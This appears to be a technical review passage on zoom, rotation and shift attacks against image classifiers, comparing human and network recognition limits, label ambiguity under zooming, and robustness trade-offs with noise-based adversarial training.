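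They applied two kinds of change to every square region of a given size in 500 photographs. A shift moves the region by one pixel. A shrink replaces the region with a square inside it whose sides are two pixels shorter. Because a program then enlarges this square to the network's input size, a shrink is a tiny zoom. On a 500 by 375 photograph, it magnifies a 300-pixel region by a factor of 1.007 and a 75-pixel region by 1.027. The zoom is usually off-centre, because the smaller square fits inside the original in nine positions and only one is central.

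ResNet was the most fragile network. Among regions 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 2% were fragile under at least one of the small changes. At 20% of the shorter side, almost 8% were. Every possible shrink changed the result for about 0.4% of the smaller regions, and this stricter test is the closest to the definition of a minimal recognisable crop.

To compare networks with people, Srivastava and colleagues paired each of 40 fragile regions with a slightly shrunken one. They resized all the pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and showed the two pictures in each pair to separate groups of 20 online workers, who chose from ten broad categories. Within a pair, people's success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence in the correct class differed by 56 points.

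The true difference in human recognition may be much smaller than 14.5 points. Two groups of 20 people would differ by chance even if they saw identical pictures. If 80% of people can recognise a picture, the average gap between two such groups is about 10 points, and if 50% can, it is about 13. If Srivastava and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap when averaging, chance could account for most of the 14.5 points, but if they let gaps in opposite directions cancel out, chance would contribute only about two or three points over 40 pairs. A large real difference would be surprising, since the crops differ by two pixels.

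The experiment also can't show how far an image may be magnified before people no longer recognise the object, because Srivastava and colleagues report only the difference between people's success rates on the two crops. A gap of 14.5 points could mean rates of 95% and 80.5%, or of 40% and 25.5%. In the second case, most people would have failed on each crop.

People and networks are fragile in different parts of an image. On six photographs from Ullman and colleagues' study, networks averaged 13.4 fragile regions per image and people averaged 5.3 minimal crops. The two sets overlapped by less than 6% on every photograph. People's minimal crops centred on meaningful parts such as an eagle's head, while the networks' fragile regions contained mostly background.

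### How the choice of crops affects the comparison

Ullman and colleagues ran computer vision models on the minimal crops they had found with people. The models' recognition fell by only 0.14 on average at the step where people's fell by 0.71. They concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, suspected that much of this difference came from how the crops were chosen. They repeated the search, replacing the human participants with BagNet-33, a network that bases its decisions on patches 33 pixels wide. At each step they kept the reduced version that the network recognised best, and they stopped when the network's probability for the correct class was below 0.5 for every reduced version. At that final step the probability fell by 0.99 on average, even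 for the best-recognised reduced version.

| Crops chosen at the limit of | Tested on | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Computer vision models | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet networks | The same networks | 0.56 |
| ImageNet networks | People | 0.145 |

Recognition drops sharply when the experimenter chose the crops at the limit of what the tested system can recognise, and only slightly when the crops come from another system's limit. The figures for people and networks aren't strictly comparable, because the human figure is the share of many individuals who recognise the object, while the network figure is a single network's probability. Averaging over different people makes the human drop more gradual.

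*Adversarial Zoom Lens* searches for the magnification at which a network does worst. Showing the resulting images to people is a fair way to check whether the original label is still correct, but not to compare how well people and networks tolerate zooming, because the magnifications were chosen to be hard for the network only. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to fix the magnifications before seeing answers from either people or networks.

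Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's results show how much the limit can vary between images, although they tested networks rather than people. They trained 16 networks on 25,000 tiny grey photographs in ten categories, one network for each even patch width from 2 to 32 pixels. Each network classified an image from its most informative patch. On 3,492 of the 5,000 test photographs, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 when the patch became two pixels narrower. The size at which this happened varied widely, even within a category. Part of each drop may come from switching to a separately trained network, but the variation is a further reason to doubt that one limit suits every image.

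### Tolerance ranges from human answers

Boyue Caroline Hu (not the Hu of the zoom attack), Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set limits on image changes directly from human answers. They reason that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect a classifier's either. About 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

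The experiment covered eight changes, including blur, frost, noise and brightness, but not zoom. For each change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people labelled every picture. They then estimated the limit in four steps:

1. Give each altered picture a score from 0 to 1 for how much it visibly differs from the original.
2. Sort the pictures by score into intervals, and smooth the results to reduce the influence of outliers.
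3. In each interval, use a one-sided binomial test to check whether people's accuracy is lower than on the originals.
4. Set the limit at the lowest score where the drop is statistically significant.

The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs. Estimates from random subsets of the answers agreed with the full results, so the limits can apply to other images from the same source. They don't carry over to different kinds of images. The limit for frost was 0.61 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

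The method could work for zoom with a different score. Hu and colleagues' score suits changes such as noise and blur, which leave everything in place, but a zoom moves almost every pixel. A tester could instead sort the pictures by magnification, or by the share of the object's bounding box still visible.

A drawback of the statistical test is that the limit depends on how many answers the tester collects. Suppose people label 95% of the original pictures correctly, and 92% of those magnified about 2×. With 100 answers at that magnification, a result this low would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the drop would not be significant. With 500 answers, the same drop would be significant, and the limit would move below 2× even though people still recognise 92% of the pictures. With a fixed level, such as Ullman and colleagues' 50%, collecting more answers does not tighten the limit.

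Hu and colleagues then require a classifier to be at least as accurate on pictures randomly altered within the human range as on the originals. This concerns average accuracy, so a classifier could meet the requirement for zoom and still have low worst-case accuracy.

### The cost of each kind of limit

None of these experiments measured how well people recognise ordinary photographs as a centred zoom increases. Ullman and colleagues' smaller crops come closest, but they mixed cropping with lower resolution and searched for informative positions. Srivastava and colleagues' shrinks were real zooms of less than 3% or so, far too small to reach the human limit in most photographs. Funke and colleagues ran their search on a network, and Hu and colleagues left zoom out. A tester who wants a limit today has to choose among imperfect options:

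| Limit | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One magnification for all images | A single number | Too strict for small objects and too loose for large or off-centre ones |
| Frame limit of each image | A bounding box for each object | Excludes zooms at which people would still recognise a partial object |
| Human limit of each image | Many people's answers for each image | Expensive |
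| Human limit pooled over many images | Several thousand answers, plus boxes if it uses the visible share | Ignores which part of the object remains |

A single magnification limit for all images is simple to apply and makes results easy to compare across papers. But to keep the object recognisable in nearly every image, the limit has to be so low that it excludes much of the range in which small objects are still recognisable and errors on them would count.

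The frame limit, the largest magnification that keeps the whole object in view, is easy to find for ImageNet because its validation images come with bounding boxes. For other photographs, someone has to draw the boxes. An error below the frame limit is strong evidence against the classifier, since the object is fully visible and larger than before. The exception is an object so small or blurred that people identify it mainly from its surroundings, which the crop removes.

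Measuring the human limit of each image takes much more work. Testing ten magnifications with 20 people each takes 200 answers per image, or 200,000 for a test set of 1,000. Each person should label a given photograph at only one magnification, because someone who has seen the wider view already knows what the close-up shows. If recognition only falls as the zoom increases, the tester can start in the middle of the range and halve it after each result. That takes at most four rounds, or 80 answers per image. With 20 answers at each magnification, the margin of error is still about 22 percentage points around a success rate of 50%.

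A pooled limit takes less work to measure. Hu and colleagues' design uses 5,000 answers on altered pictures for each type of change, and as many on the originals. They calculate that this takes 1,000 seconds of viewing, not counting the time people need to respond. If the experiment measures recognition against the visible share of the object, each image's box gives the magnification that corresponds to the pooled result. For example, if people's accuracy held up until half of the box was out of view, the limit would be 1.58× for the large object in the earlier table, 2.22× for the off-centre one and 7.9× for the small one.

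A tester can also lower the weight of the original label gradually instead of setting a hard limit. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) does this for training on cropped images, reducing the target confidence in the label as less of the image remains visible. The method assumes that one curve relating visibility to confidence fits all images. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) traces the curve's shape to an experiment in which people's accuracy on partly hidden objects stayed high under mild to moderate occlusion and then fell towards chance.

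For a zoom, such a curve would have to use the visible share of the object. The visible share of the whole image at magnification m is 1/m² for every photograph, so at m = 2 the label would get the same weight whether the object was still fully in view or had lost two thirds of its area.

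## When zooming changes the correct label

A limit based on recognition works when a picture shows one object, because the object's name stays correct until people can no longer recognise it. In a scene with several nameable objects, zooming can change which name is correct while everything in view is still easy to recognise.

### A desk and its keyboard

Take a photograph labelled "desk". In the classifier's frame of 224 by 224 pixels, the desktop measures 200 by 100 pixels, and a keyboard of 70 by 28 pixels lies in the middle of it. "Computer keyboard" is also an ImageNet class. A photographer zooms in with a lens, so the picture stays sharp:

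| Magnification | Share of the desk's box in the frame | Share of the keyboard's box in the frame | Share of the picture that is keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 100% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 4% | 40% | 100% |

At m = 1 and m = 2, both names are correct. At m = 4, half of the picture is keyboard and the rest is bare wood, which could belong to a table or a shelf. At m = 8, only keys are visible.

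A classifier that answers "desk" at all four magnifications gets a perfect score against the original label. At m = 8, however, "desk" describes the room where the photograph was taken, not the zoomed image. If a second photograph, labelled "studio couch", shows the same keyboard on a sofa, the two images can be identical at m = 8. The classifier then has to give both the same label, and "computer keyboard" is correct for both, while "desk" is wrong for the sofa.

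At m = 8 the desk is out of view, though one could defend "desk" as a sensible inference, since keyboards usually lie on desks and people rely on context too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of white cream on skin, which people take for sunscreen on a beach and for body paint at a festival. That example differs from the desk because the context is in the picture and helps to name something visible.

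A different classifier might switch from "desk" to "computer keyboard" at m = 4. This classifier is right at every magnification, but a test that accepts only the original label would count two successful attacks on it.

### The stop sign beside a lake

Zooming out raises the same problem by bringing new things into the frame. In Hu and Shi's phone test, a sign 12 metres away at 0.5× would be about 8 pixels wide in the classifier's input, or roughly a thousandth of the picture's area. ResNet50 labelled this view "park bench" from straight ahead, "lakeside" from 30° and "stone wall" from 45°. Across all distances, it labelled the view "lakeside" from six of the nine positions at 0.5×.

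Such labels may be correct, although Hu and Shi expect people to ignore the background and see a street sign. They acknowledge that the scenery is there when they describe the background as "environmental noise such as Lakeside and Pole". "Lakeside" and "pole" make up 24 of the 65 wrong labels in the test, so accepting them wherever they occur would leave 41. Many of the others, including 14 cases of "lawn mower" and one of "whippet", are probably mistakes.

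Hu and Shi are right that the largest thing in a picture is not always what people notice. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark the objects that a person notices immediately. The annotators marked a small hockey puck, but not a doormat that took up most of its picture. A stop sign is designed to be noticed. But the team gave up labelling objects only a few dozen pixels across. Annotators could recognise these only from context and after zooming in, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked.

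An experiment could settle what people see in the photographs. It could use the task that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) used in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They showed people a photograph with a short list of labels, and asked them to choose one label for each distinct object and to say which object was the main one. For the stop sign, the list could contain "street sign", "lakeside", "pole", "park bench" and "lawn mower". As in a test of recognition limits, each person should see only one of the photographs.

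One group of people should see the full photograph, where the distant sign would span about 94 of 4,000 pixels, and another group should see the 224-pixel version, where it would span 8. If most people in the second group chose "street sign" as the main object and rejected "lakeside", the attack would still count as valid. If they accepted both labels, "lakeside" would be correct but would miss the main object. If they could not find the sign, the zoom would have changed the correct label.

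Asking people only "Does this picture contain a street sign?" would favour the attackers, because Tsipras and colleagues found that people who judge one label at a time often approve several that cannot all be true. For a car, though, the question that matters is whether a sign is present, and a lake in the background does not change the answer. A classifier that must choose one label for the whole scene is unsuited to that task.

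### How many photographs have several correct labels

ImageNet's labels come from the search terms used to find the photographs. The workers who checked the labels were told to ignore other objects, so nobody recorded them. Several teams have since relabelled the validation images.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected label suggestions from six models. They kept the original label without further checks where all the models agreed with it. Five people judged the suggested labels for each of the other 24,889 images. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had no labels left. About 29% of the rechecked images showed several objects or belonged to a class with a duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". That is about 14% of the whole validation set, and probably an underestimate, because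 nobody looked for second objects in the other half.

Tsipras and colleagues examined 10,000 validation images and found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. The label is therefore not a reliable guide to where people's attention goes, which weakens any argument that assumes it is.

The 2026 audits give higher figures. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the 1,000 classes, reports several labels for about 40% of the images and no valid label for about 5%. Volkov and colleagues then relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult model predictions. They found several labels for 33.3% of the images, no valid label for 3.8%, and an incorrect original label for about 12%. One photograph whose original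 label is "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including "desk", "computer keyboard" and "space bar".

Some of these extra labels describe the same object (an agaric is also a mushroom, for example), so no crop can separate them. Tsipras and colleagues counted distinct objects, so their 21.6% is probably closer to the share of photographs in which zooming can favour one correct label over another.

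Classifiers also learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. More than three quarters of the "desktop computer" images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculate that picking a correct label at random would match the original label about 30% of the time for this class, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. A zoom can make a classifier switch from the label ImageNet uses to another that is also correct.

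This could account for some of the 33.7% success rate that Hu and Shi report for ResNet50. If 216 of their 1,000 test images showed several objects, and the search switched every one of those images to another correct label, only 121 of the 337 successes would be real errors. If the share of such images were 33.3%, as in the latest audit, almost none would be. Neither result is likely, because the crops were probably mild and the examples in the paper, such as brain coral labelled "flatworm", look like ordinary misclassifications.

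### Training crops without the labelled object

The standard training recipe creates the same mismatch in many training examples, because a random crop keeps the label of the whole photograph. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A crop may contain only the barn, but the network is still trained to label it "ox".

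Yun and colleagues took 100 random crops from each validation image and compared them with the boxes around the labelled objects. In 8% of the crops, no part of the box was in view. If the training images are similar, about 100,000 of the 1.28 million crops in each pass through the training set also miss the box completely.

They also report that only 23.5% of the crops have an intersection over union with the box above 0.5. This is the area that the crop and the box share divided by the area that they cover together. A crop that contains the whole object can still score below 0.5. An average ImageNet object fills 35.8% of its photograph, so even the complete photograph would score only 0.36.

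To correct the labels, Yun and colleagues ran a strong classifier over each training photograph and stored its predictions on a 15 by 15 grid. During training, each crop received labels from the part of the grid it covered. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. Labeling crops separately and allowing several labels per image each helped a little on their own. Accuracy was 78.4% when each crop had its own single label, and 78.5% when all crops of a photograph shared the same several labels. A single new label for the whole photograph gave no gain.

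*Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (2018) presents crops without the object as an advantage. A network trained to match a patch of sky to a class learns that the picture probably shows something like a plane or a bird. Learning such associations helps on ordinary photographs, but it could also lead a network to label a picture of keys "desk".

The harm may be concentrated in certain classes. According to *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), random cropping lowers accuracy for 12.3% of ImageNet's classes, and "cassette player" loses 22 points on average. The affected class names show no pattern, so crops that leave out the object are only one possible cause.

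### Labels that outlast the object

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied image changes that alter the correct label but not the classifier's prediction, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. They built a network that can run backwards, from its outputs to a picture. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the rest of the network's outputs for another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

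Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how a defence can cause this error. Write O(x) for the label people give to image x, and f(x) for the classifier's label. Starting from an image on which the two agree, a small change to x′ can go wrong in two ways:

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
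- Excessive invariance: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x) and people can still name what x′ shows.

Each image has a smallest change that alters its correct label. A defence that makes the classifier keep the same label under larger changes forces an error.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a classifier with a certificate. For 87% of the test digits, a proof guaranteed that the classifier would label the original correctly and keep that label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was sound, but the original label was often wrong for the altered digit. The researchers altered 100 digits by computer and 50 by hand within that limit, and asked 40 people to label altered and unaltered digits. The classifier kept the original label for 96 of the 100 digits altered by computer but agreed with people on only 63. It agreed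 with people 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand.

The same reasoning applies to a zoom, although neither study tested one. In the desk photograph, "desk" stops being correct somewhere between m = 2 and m = 8. If a training method requires the label "desk" up to m = 8 and succeeds, the classifier will be wrong at the upper end of that range. Whether it can succeed depends on the other training pictures. If every keyboard in them lies on a desk, the classifier can learn to label keys "desk" and pass every test drawn from the same collection. If some keyboards lie on sofas, the method requires "desk" for some close-ups of keys and "sofa" for others that look much the same.

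Yun and colleagues work out what standard training does with two conflicting labels that are equally common, and the result extends to other proportions. Suppose the same crop of keys carries the label "computer keyboard" in a share q of cases and "desk" in the rest. If the network gives "computer keyboard" a probability of p, its average loss is:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.7, the network still labels the crop "computer keyboard", but with less confidence. Occasional bad crops may therefore have little effect on the predicted label. A rule that labels most close-ups of keyboards "desk" would push q below 0.5 and change that label.

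### Scoring a zoomed picture

The two classifiers in the desk example get very different results depending on which labels the tester accepts. One always gives "desk", and the other switches to "computer keyboard" at m = 4:

| Labels that count as correct | Always "desk" | Switches to "computer keyboard" |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | Right at all four magnifications | Wrong at m = 4 and m = 8 |
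| Any label accepted for the whole photograph | Right at all four | Right at all four |
| Labels with at least 30% of their box in the frame | Wrong at m = 4 and m = 8 | Right at all four |
| Labels people give to each crop | Wrong at m = 8, perhaps at m = 4 | Right at all four |

Accepting several labels per image is the easiest change, because Beyer and colleagues and Volkov and colleagues have published lists of them. When Taesiri and colleagues accepted the original label or any of the 2020 labels, ResNet-50's accuracy with the standard crop rose from 75.75% to 82.97%. But a list made for the whole photograph still includes "desk" when the desk has left the frame, so accepting any label on the list cannot reveal excessive invariance.

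Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around objects of all 1,000 classes, so a tester can calculate how much of each box remains in the frame after zooming and remove labels that fall below a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose, however. At m = 8, only 40% of the keyboard's box is in the frame, so a threshold of 50% would reject "computer keyboard" even though the picture shows nothing else. Boxes also don't show whether one object hides another. At m = 8, 4% of the desk's box is still in the frame, but the keyboard covers all of that part.

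Volkov and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by making crops with only one annotated object. They extend each box outwards until it would meet another, and leave out boxes that already overlap. A tester could zoom between the extended crop and the original box, and the single label would stay correct throughout. However, only 38,628 of the 96,051 boxes qualify, which excludes cases such as a keyboard on a desk.

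Having people label each crop afresh solves the problem of partial and hidden objects. *Label Refinery* (2018) calls this infeasible for training, where the number of possible crops is enormous, but a test needs far fewer. If five people labelled 1,000 photographs at four magnifications, they would give 20,000 answers, compared with the roughly 190,000 that Beyer and colleagues collected. The tester has to include crops on which the classifier kept its label as well as those on which it changed. Checking only the changes would show that some apparent errors were correct, but it would miss cases where the classifier still answers "desk" after the desk has left the frame.

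## Zoom compared with norm-bounded attacks

A norm-bounded attack changes pixel values but keeps the image within a small distance ε of the original. The same kind of limit doesn't work for a zoom, because the pixel distance depends on the image's content as well as the magnification.

### The pixel distance of a 1% zoom

Take a picture 224 pixels wide and high, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge between the two is 100 pixels to the right of the centre. A zoom of m = 1.01 moves the edge to 101 pixels from the centre, so one column of pixels turns from white to black and nothing else changes. (Interpolation alters these values by less than 1%, which the figures here ignore.) The distances are:

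ℓ∞ distance = 1

ℓ2 distance = √(224 rows × 3 colour channels × 1²) = √672 ≈ 25.9

Noise limits are usually far smaller than the distances produced by zooming. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) sets an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) on small photographs. The 1% zoom produces 64 times that distance. Noise that changes all 150,528 values in the picture by the full 4/255 has an ℓ2 distance of only 6.1.

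A second image has a smooth ramp instead of the edge, with brightness rising evenly from 0 at the left side of the frame to 1 at the right. The same zoom moves the content at the sides by 1.1 pixels, but neighbouring pixels differ by only 1/223, so no value changes by more than 0.005. The ℓ2 distance is 1.1. The zoom is well inside the limit for the ramp but far outside it for the edge, although the magnification is the same and a person would hardly notice either change.

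For a smooth picture, the change in a pixel's value is roughly its displacement multiplied by the local slope:

change in value ≈ u × (1 − 1/m) × slope

Here u is the distance from the centre and the slope is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. On the ramp, a zoom stays within 4/255 up to about m = 1.03. At the sharp edge, it exceeds that limit at about m = 1.00016, when the edge has moved 1/64 of a pixel. The same ε therefore allows about 200 times as much zoom on the ramp as at the edge.

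Most photographs contain sharp edges, so almost any noticeable zoom falls outside a normal noise limit. A classifier could resist every change within the limit and still fail at a zoom of m = 1.01. Raising ε to 1 to cover the change at a sharp edge would not help, because every possible picture is within an ℓ∞ distance of 1, including pictures of other objects.

### Measures that suit a zoom

The simplest alternative is to limit the magnification, m. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 means the same thing whatever the photograph shows. If a test includes zooming out, the logarithm of m is a convenient scale because it puts m = 2 and m = 0.5 equally far from m = 1. But a tester can't use magnification to judge whether a 10% zoom is a larger change than a 5° rotation.

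Zoom can be compared with other spatial changes by displacement, the distance that each pixel's content moves. In a frame 224 pixels wide, a zoom of 1.1 and a rotation of 5° both move the corners by about 14 pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a more flexible attack, in which every pixel has its own direction and distance of displacement. The attack searches for displacements that cause a wrong label while keeping the local distortion small, so neighbouring pixels should move by nearly the same amount. In the paper's human study, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) summarises, people found the warped images closer to the originals than images altered by two common noise attacks.

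ADef, which *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes as a related attack, builds up a warp in repeated steps. A natural measure of such a warp is its longest displacement. At m = 1.25, a zoom moves the content at the corners by 32 pixels, but the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.2 of a pixel. This zoom would therefore count as a large change under a limit on the longest displacement but a mild one under a limit on local distortion between neighbours.

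A third measure is path length, the sum of the pixel distances between successive pictures as the zoom increases in tiny steps. For the sharp edge, a zoom of 1.04 moves the edge four pixels and turns four columns black. The direct ℓ2 distance is √4 × 25.9, or 51.8, but the path length is 4 × 25.9, or 103.7. Path length grows in proportion to the movement, while the direct distance grows with its square root. Manitest (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) and ManiFool (Kanbak and colleagues, 2018) use path lengths of this kind. They look for the shortest path to a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and the path may combine several kinds of transformation.

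Applied to the two example pictures, the measures give these values for a zoom of 1.01:

| Measure | Sharp edge | Smooth ramp |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance | 1 | 0.005 |
| ℓ2 distance | 25.9 | 1.1 |
| Path length | 25.9 | 1.1 |
| Magnification | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Longest displacement | 1.6 pixels | 1.6 pixels |

Path length still depends on the picture's content. Engstrom and colleagues also find it harder to interpret than a plain range of angles and shifts. For a test of zoom alone, magnification is the clearest choice, and displacement is useful when the test includes other spatial attacks.

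None of these measures shows that the original label is still correct, but a tester can check that by asking people to classify the changed images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of attack that are not norm-bounded, such as laying geometric masks over the image. To check one of the most damaging masks, they asked six people to sort masked photographs into ten classes. The people's average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the densest version of the mask. None of the six attacks was a zoom, a rotation or a shift, but the same check would work for a zoom.

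### Searching over rotations and shifts

The most detailed comparison of search methods for spatial attacks concerns rotations and shifts, not zooms. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to 24 pixels on images of 299 by 299. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several ways of choosing the transformation:

| Choice of transformation | Effort per image | Accuracy |
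|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.96% |
| One at random | 1 try | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 200 steps | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten at random | 10 tries | 47.83% |
| Worst on a grid | Up to 775 tries | 31.42% |

The gradient search did barely more damage than a single random try, which is surprising because gradient searches are the standard way to find adversarial noise. A gradient search calculates how the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the correct label, changes with each setting. It then adjusts the settings to raise the loss.

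A gradient-based search climbs to a nearby peak in the loss and stops. Suppose the loss for a zoomed picture is 0.3 at m = 1.00, 0.5 at 1.02, 0.4 at 1.04 and 1.2 at 1.08. A search that starts at 1.00 stops at 1.02, where a small step in either direction lowers the loss, and never reaches the higher peak at 1.08. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many such low peaks. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, they found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

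Earlier studies of noise found that searches from different starting points reach similarly high peaks in the loss, so it matters little which peak the attacker finds. An attacker also can't try every combination of noise, because even two options for each of 150,528 values would require 2 to the power of 150,528 pictures. A rotation with a shift has only three settings and a centred zoom has one, so an attacker can try a whole grid. The repeated changes in the snail's label as the crop tightens suggest that the loss is uneven for zooms too. If so, an evaluation that uses only gradients will overstate a classifier's resistance to zooming. The same problem could affect ManiFool, which also follows gradients and may miss a shorter path to an error.

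Across the ten random tries, errors clustered in certain images, as they do with small shifts of the crop. If each try caused an error independently at the average rate, only about 1% of the images would survive all ten, whereas 47.83% did. Most images had only a few damaging points on the grid, but for a sizeable minority a fifth or more of the points caused an error.

Rotations and shifts can cause errors even when they push none of the picture out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the photographs on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the padded pictures. Accuracy still fell from 73.60% to 15.38% under the grid search, and to 28.03% with shifts alone. The filling around the picture may still matter, because networks trained with black filling lost significant accuracy when the researchers filled the gaps with mirrored content, and vice versa.

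It is uncertain how much of this applies to zooming. Among images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the grid search caused errors on 20% with shifts alone, 41% with rotations alone and 59% with both. The zoom search in *Adversarial Zoom Lens* fooled a ResNet50 on 33.7%. The searches covered ranges too different to support a ranking, but zooms may do less harm than rotations of 30° because standard training crops show objects at many sizes, while photographs rarely show a dog or a car tilted that far.

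### Noise training does not protect against spatial attacks

The usual defence against noise is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether networks trained this way against ℓ∞ noise also resist rotations and shifts. On MNIST, accuracy under the grid search was 26.02% for an ordinary network and 1.20% for the noise-trained one. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 2.80% for the ordinary network and 6.02% for the noise-trained one, a gain too small to be of practical use. They did not run a comparable test on ImageNet.

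Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 and added an attack that combines noise with a rotation and a shift:

| Training | Unchanged images | Noise | Rotation and shift | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% | 0.00% |
| Against noise | 84.92% | 56.63% | 18.51% | 4.49% |
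| Against rotations and shifts | 94.91% | 0.01% | 81.98% | 0.00% |
| Against each and the combination | 83.65% | 54.00% | 76.01% | 40.24% |

Each kind of training helps almost only against its own attack, so a tester can't tell from noise results alone whether a network would give an image the same label after a slight reframing. The network in the last row was trained on noise, on rotations and shifts, or on both combined, with one of the three chosen at random for each image. It came close to the noise-trained network under noise, but under rotations and shifts it scored about six points below the network trained only on those.

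Combining noise with a rotation and shift causes more errors than either attack alone. Engstrom and colleagues found that the drops in accuracy roughly add up, so if noise lowers accuracy by 20 points and a rotation with a shift lowers it by 15, the two together lower it by about 35. Tramèr and Boneh made the two attacks share one limit, so that an attacker who used 40% of the allowed noise, for example, could use only 60% of the allowed rotation and shift. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the better of the two full attacks for each image, but 56.0% against mixtures.

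An uploader could combine noise with a zoom by cropping the photograph first and then adding noise to the result. Rowe and colleagues also add the noise last in their tests, so it fits the final position of every pixel. Adding the noise before the zoom can weaken the attack, because resampling disturbs the noise.

### Whether one kind of robustness costs the other

Noise training may fail to help against spatial attacks simply because the networks were never trained on them. Tramèr and Boneh argue that robustness to noise also conflicts with robustness to spatial attacks, and they prove this for a simplified task. In this task, each image has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that is usually close to the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature leans towards the label by only a tiny amount, η, but together they are informative.

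Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.02. Their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sum is right about 97.7% of the time. Noise of 2η, or 0.04 per feature, reverses the average to −200, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. The same noise barely affects a classifier that uses only the strong feature. If that feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.3%.

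A rotation or shift has the opposite effect. It can move the strong feature to any of N positions, so a classifier that checks only one position will miss it. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them changes nothing. A classifier can avoid the problem by using only the weak features outside those N positions, but it is then vulnerable to noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that when N is large, the average error under the two attacks can't fall much below 50%, the rate for guessing. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

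A zoom should create a weaker conflict in this model, because a feature at the centre stays where it is and one 20 pixels away moves outwards by only 5 pixels at m = 1.25. Real networks can also recognise a feature wherever it appears, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible but does not show how large it is in practice.

On CIFAR-10, training against both attacks lowered accuracy moderately. A network trained only against noise had 71.0% accuracy under noise. Training against both attacks gave 65.7% when the attacker could choose the more damaging one for each image, 5.3 points below what would have been possible without a conflict. The networks trained against both attacks labelled all their training images correctly even under attack, so accuracy fell only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised examples because they could not find features that resist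 both attacks.

They also mention a way around part of the conflict. Rotated and shifted pictures have black corners or borders, so a program could detect these and send such pictures to a network trained against rotations, and all others to the noise-trained network. This would give the best average accuracy over the two attacks, but the program couldn't detect zooming in, which leaves no black border.

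Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations instead of the most damaging ones. This is closer to ordinary use. For a network called VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training | Unchanged images | Noise up to 8/255 | Random rotation up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Noise | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
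| Noise, then rotations | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| Rotations, then both with rising limits | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

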